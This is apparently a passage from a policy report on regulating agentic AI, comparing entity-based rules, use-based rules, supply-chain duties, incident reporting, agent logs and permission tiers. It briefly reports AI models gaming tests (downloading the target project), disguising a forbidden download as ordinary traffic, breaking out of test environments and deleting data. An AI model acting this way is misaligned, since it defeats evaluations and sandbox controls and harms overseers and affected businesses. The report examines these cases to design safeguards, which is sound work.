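Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest case for putting safety duties on large AI companies. The duties would apply to any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whatever the size of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute thresholds become outdated too quickly. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A company's spending changes more slowly, and legislators can follow it more easily.

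Developers also know their models best. Some of the most worrying tendencies, such as deceiving people, may arise during training, and the furniture wholesaler has no way to detect them. Only about five to ten American companies develop frontier models, so a regulator with few technical staff could concentrate on them and leave start-ups alone.

Safeguards in a model also reach every customer. If OpenAI trains a model to ask before deleting records, the wholesaler benefits without doing anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that flaws spread the same way, since one weakness in a widely used system could cause countless others to fail. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's processes fail.

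Others would demand more of the same companies. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, would require all frontier developers to join a self-regulatory body whose rules have the force of law.

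None of this would do much about the purchasing agent, because the manufacturer runs a modified Qwen model on its own computers, where Alibaba can't see or cap its orders. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is about catastrophic risks at the frontier, and they admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They expect frontier companies to build and control most of the widely used systems, which fits ChatGPT better than business platforms such as Breeze.

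### Regulating uses and leaving development alone

In Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, written before the bill passed, the technology lawyer Neil Chilson attacks its revenue threshold. A model trained with 10^26 operations, he argues, is no safer because a lean start-up trained it. Thresholds also distort growth, as companies try to stay just below them. Chilson expects most large companies to license a model and customise it, which he reads SB 53 as leaving free of duties, and he predicts that California will then legislate for those companies too. (A reader replied that fine-tuning might count, which is the ambiguity described earlier.)

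Someone can criticize thresholds without wanting to regulate uses instead. Chilson thinks SB 53's burdens outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also dislikes fixed thresholds, but it wants Congress to commission a better definition based on what models can do.

When the computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed SB 1047 in 2024, he compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Lawmakers regulate those products and don't hold the motor's maker responsible for all of them. In his veto message, Governor Newsom similarly objected that the bill applied whether or not anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting.

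Ng's argument fits the purchasing agent well. The agent is dangerous because it has authority to spend $5 million, and a rule about large automated orders would apply whether the model came from Alibaba or OpenAI. It would also cover the many good models trained below the thresholds.

However, lawmakers have to describe the regulated uses in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs and services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a business advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advert. They also cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economies gain from new technologies mostly when many people experiment with them. Requiring risk plans and impact assessments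 discourages people from experimenting.

Better drafting could solve the problem with the job advert, but it can't help a deployer with a flaw in the model itself that they can't see or repair. The EU's list of regulated uses is already long, yet it doesn't cover the purchasing agent because nobody thought to include buying parts.

### Dividing duties along the chain

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) studied British rules on online content and financial services, data protection law, and the EU AI Act, with funding from Microsoft. They observe that regulation normally assumes a company knows and can control the risks of its activity. With agents, much of that knowledge and control lies with others in the supply chain.

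As with the recruitment agent, each company knows only part of the system. Builders, whom the paper calls deployers, adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically skilled than developers. Suppliers may keep weaknesses secret or be unaware of them, and some weaknesses appear only when several companies' software runs together.

Reed and colleagues would therefore assign responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The regulated company that uses the AI would still be primarily responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that registering a company as an agent's owner does not, by itself, make it responsible for layers it can't control.

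When companies share a duty, each can easily leave it to the others. If an agent deleted a database, the developer could blame the permissions, the builder could blame the model, and the deployer could blame both. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* warns that unclear boundaries can produce duplicated work and gaps in enforcement. A law that divides responsibility therefore has to give each company a specific task, such as requiring the builder to supply a working stop button, rather than just require everyone to take reasonable care.

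### How much a scaffold adds

If scaffolds greatly increase what a model can do, a developer that tests only the model will miss a lot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised success on software tasks by almost 40% over the best model in a simple loop. But the Institute's later tests showed signs that this gap was narrowing.

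Other programming results support the same conclusion. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on software repairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, but the later Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding scaffolds did not significantly outperform METR's general ones.

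*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. It had a larger effect on token use, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

Programming may be a special case. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, while GPT-5.5's gap was six points. Opus was the most capable Anthropic model in the study and gained the most, so better models don't always depend less on their scaffolds. Some of the effect may come from the tools, because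 the simplest scaffold had a different way of browsing the web.

The size of the effect depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely results from different scaffolds agree on which models are best, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimates ran from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing research, with wide margins of error.

All these studies measure whether an agent completes its task, not how much damage it could do. An agent might repair 97% of bugs in each of two scaffolds, even if one restricts it to a copy of the code and the other gives it the password to the live database. The coding results support the claim that developers can estimate an agent's skill fairly well, but they don't weaken the case for duties on builders and deployers, who decide what the agent can reach.

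### Whether safeguards reach the customer

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether a model's safety scores change when the model runs inside a scaffold. It ran about 60,000 evaluations of six models for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Two common scaffolds changed the combined scores by less than one point. A third, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model, lowered them by 7.3 points, largely because the copies often didn't receive the multiple-choice options.

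Individual models differed widely from the averages. With the question-splitting scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on sycophancy, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. A developer therefore can't predict how every customer's scaffold will affect its model. The tests also examined answers rather than actions, and an agent that answers safety questions well may still delete the wrong file.

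Fine-tuning is a bigger threat to safeguards. *GradShield* (2026) summarises a large body of evidence that training on harmless examples can make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests, whether its weights are open or closed. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made three families of models less safe and one consistently safer, while the result in a fifth family depended on the model's size.

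A builder can't settle the question with one quick test either. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the grading program (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). Automated graders were unreliable on the incoherent text that some fine-tuned models produced.

Who should check a fine-tuned model depends on where the fine-tuning happens. If a builder fine-tunes through an API, the developer runs the job and could test the model before and after. Only the pump manufacturer can run these tests on its Qwen model. Most builders only write prompts, so a duty to retest after fine-tuning would affect relatively few of them.

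### What a small company can realistically test

Starace, an independent researcher, completed 5,907 test runs, so a five-person company could presumably run a serious test too. But Starace had free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute and a ready-made set of questions with known answers. Even so, the results were difficult to interpret because a software fault spoiled many runs, and counting those runs as failures would have cut the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14.

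A builder usually needs a test for its own agent's job, and good tests are hard to write. Dan and colleagues had to repair or discard 480 of the 731 tasks in a widely used programming benchmark. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 tasks that earlier checks had flagged, about two hours each. At that rate, a builder with 50 tasks would need around 100 hours, plus the time to write them. Agents can also cheat. In 25 of Dan and colleagues' 642 runs with internet access, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the project it was supposed to be repairing.

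Rare disasters are even harder to find. If an agent makes a ruinous mistake once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks will miss it about 90% of the time. A company would need roughly 3,000 runs without such a mistake to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, and the test would have to resemble real work.

A spending cap, by contrast, doesn't require an estimate of how often the agent goes wrong. Small companies can also give an agent a copy of a database to work on, require approval for deletions and keep logs. These facts favour dividing the duties unequally. Developers should test the model and tell builders about its weaknesses. Builders should supply controls that work, and deployers should set them and watch what the agent does. Extensive testing makes most sense for large platforms, which can spread its cost over thousands of customers, and for the few agents that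 could do severe damage.

### Incident reports from deployers

A law could require any organisation to report when its agent seriously harms someone else, for instance by causing more than $100,000 of damage or stopping another business from operating. It would cover the manufacturer whose cancelled orders closed a foundry. With a high threshold, most deployers would never file a report, and those that did might spend a day or two on it. The government would also need staff to read the reports, and that would probably cost more than the filing.

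Deployers should also have to send the technical details to the builder and the developer. One deleted database might be bad luck, but if twenty companies report that the same model deletes files after a failed command, the developer can correct the model for everyone.

Incident reports come too late to protect the first victim. Deployers may also fail to notice an incident, or may not report it because the report could help someone sue them. Legislators could limit the use of reports in court, but they would have to make sure victims could still get the evidence. The law would also leave out near misses unless it encouraged deployers to report them voluntarily.

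### Agent identification and logs

When an agent damages another company's systems, the victim may not know whose agent it was. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* presents this as the fundamental problem in governing agents. It draws a comparison with corporations, which have registered names and identifiable assets and can be sued. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register of which company holds each layer of an AI system, from the computers it runs on to the logs of its conduct.

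A modest version would require builders to give each agent an identifier that it sends to outside systems. Deployers would have to register a contact address and keep logs for six months, the minimum the EU already sets for high-risk systems. The software should be fairly cheap, but storing the logs safely would cost more because they can contain personal data and trade secrets. Registering each deployment makes more sense than registering every running copy, which would be impractical because an agent may start dozens of helpers and close them within minutes.

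The payroll company whose records the security firm's agent copied would benefit most, because it would know whom to call. The foundry would gain nothing, since the manufacturer's agent already used a valid account. Criminals wouldn't register, and they can run open-weight models without any supplier's help. Authorised security tests would need an exception, because an agent that announces itself can't imitate an attacker.

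### New high-risk uses in Annex III

The European Commission could add uses to Annex III of the AI Act. Providers of systems for those uses would then have to meet the full set of high-risk requirements, while deployers would have lighter duties. This is the most expensive of these options for each company it covers, and a five-person builder would struggle to afford it.

It would also miss many of the gaps, because the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. The Commission could add an agent that restarts a phone network, an idea its May 2026 review left open, but it couldn't add one that buys bearings unless the EU's legislators changed the Act. A new entry would also treat all systems with the same purpose alike, even if one only gives advice and another can act on it.

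### Duties that grow with permissions

A law could instead set tiers of duties based on what an agent can do. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that risks often rise as agents gain new permissions, without a matching rise in legal obligations. The tiers might look like this.

| What the agent can do | Example | Possible duties |
|---|---|---|
| Read and draft | Summarise suppliers' contracts | None beyond general law |
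| Make changes the company can undo | Update records that have a backup | Keep a log |
| Make changes that are hard to undo | Delete live records; place orders up to $50,000 | Spending or deletion limits; a tested way to stop the agent |
| Run dangerous equipment, enter other companies' systems or commit very large sums | Switch off part of a grid; place a $5 million order | Testing before use; a named person in charge; human approval for the most serious actions |

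Deployers would carry most of these duties because they grant the agent's permissions. Builders would have to supply the limits, logs and stop functions. The law would add no costs for agents that only read, so it would barely affect most small businesses. The manufacturer could still raise its agent's limit to $5 million after testing the agent and putting someone in charge of it.

This approach also makes auditing easier. An auditor can see from a company's account settings whether an agent can delete a database, whereas its intended purpose depends on sales materials and can be hard to determine. The auditor would have to check what the agent can access, not just count its tools. The simplest scaffold that Dan and colleagues tested had only one tool, a command line, which can do almost anything on a computer.

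Tiers would miss an agent that gains access nobody gave it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of their test environment. Barriers outside the agent can help. In tests by Dan and colleagues, a Gemini model disguised a forbidden download as ordinary traffic to its own supplier, but the network restriction still blocked it. Tiers would also underrate harm done with words alone. A sales agent that can only send email would rank low, even if it pressured confused customers into ruinous purchases.

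Of the four options, this one fits the missing duties best. It ties duties to what makes agents dangerous, and it puts little burden on companies that tightly restrict their agents. Legislators should combine it with incident reports, which would help them see where they had set the tiers wrongly.

### Singapore's guidance for deployers

Singapore has already published a framework with advice along these lines. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced it on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first framework written specifically for agents. The agency responsible for the framework updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework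 for Agentic AI* (2026).

The framework is meant for any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it built or bought them. It recommends assessing and limiting the risks beforehand, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. For the manufacturer, this could mean capping orders, naming a purchasing manager who is accountable for the agent, blocking mass cancellations, and teaching staff when to step in. The manufacturer could do all of this without changing the model or asking Alibaba for anything.

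Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* confirms that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Careful companies will probably find the advice useful, but companies can ignore it without penalty until something goes wrong. A government that wanted to go further could require companies to limit agents that can make irreversible changes and to name who is responsible for them, while keeping the guidance voluntary for agents that only read or make reversible changes.
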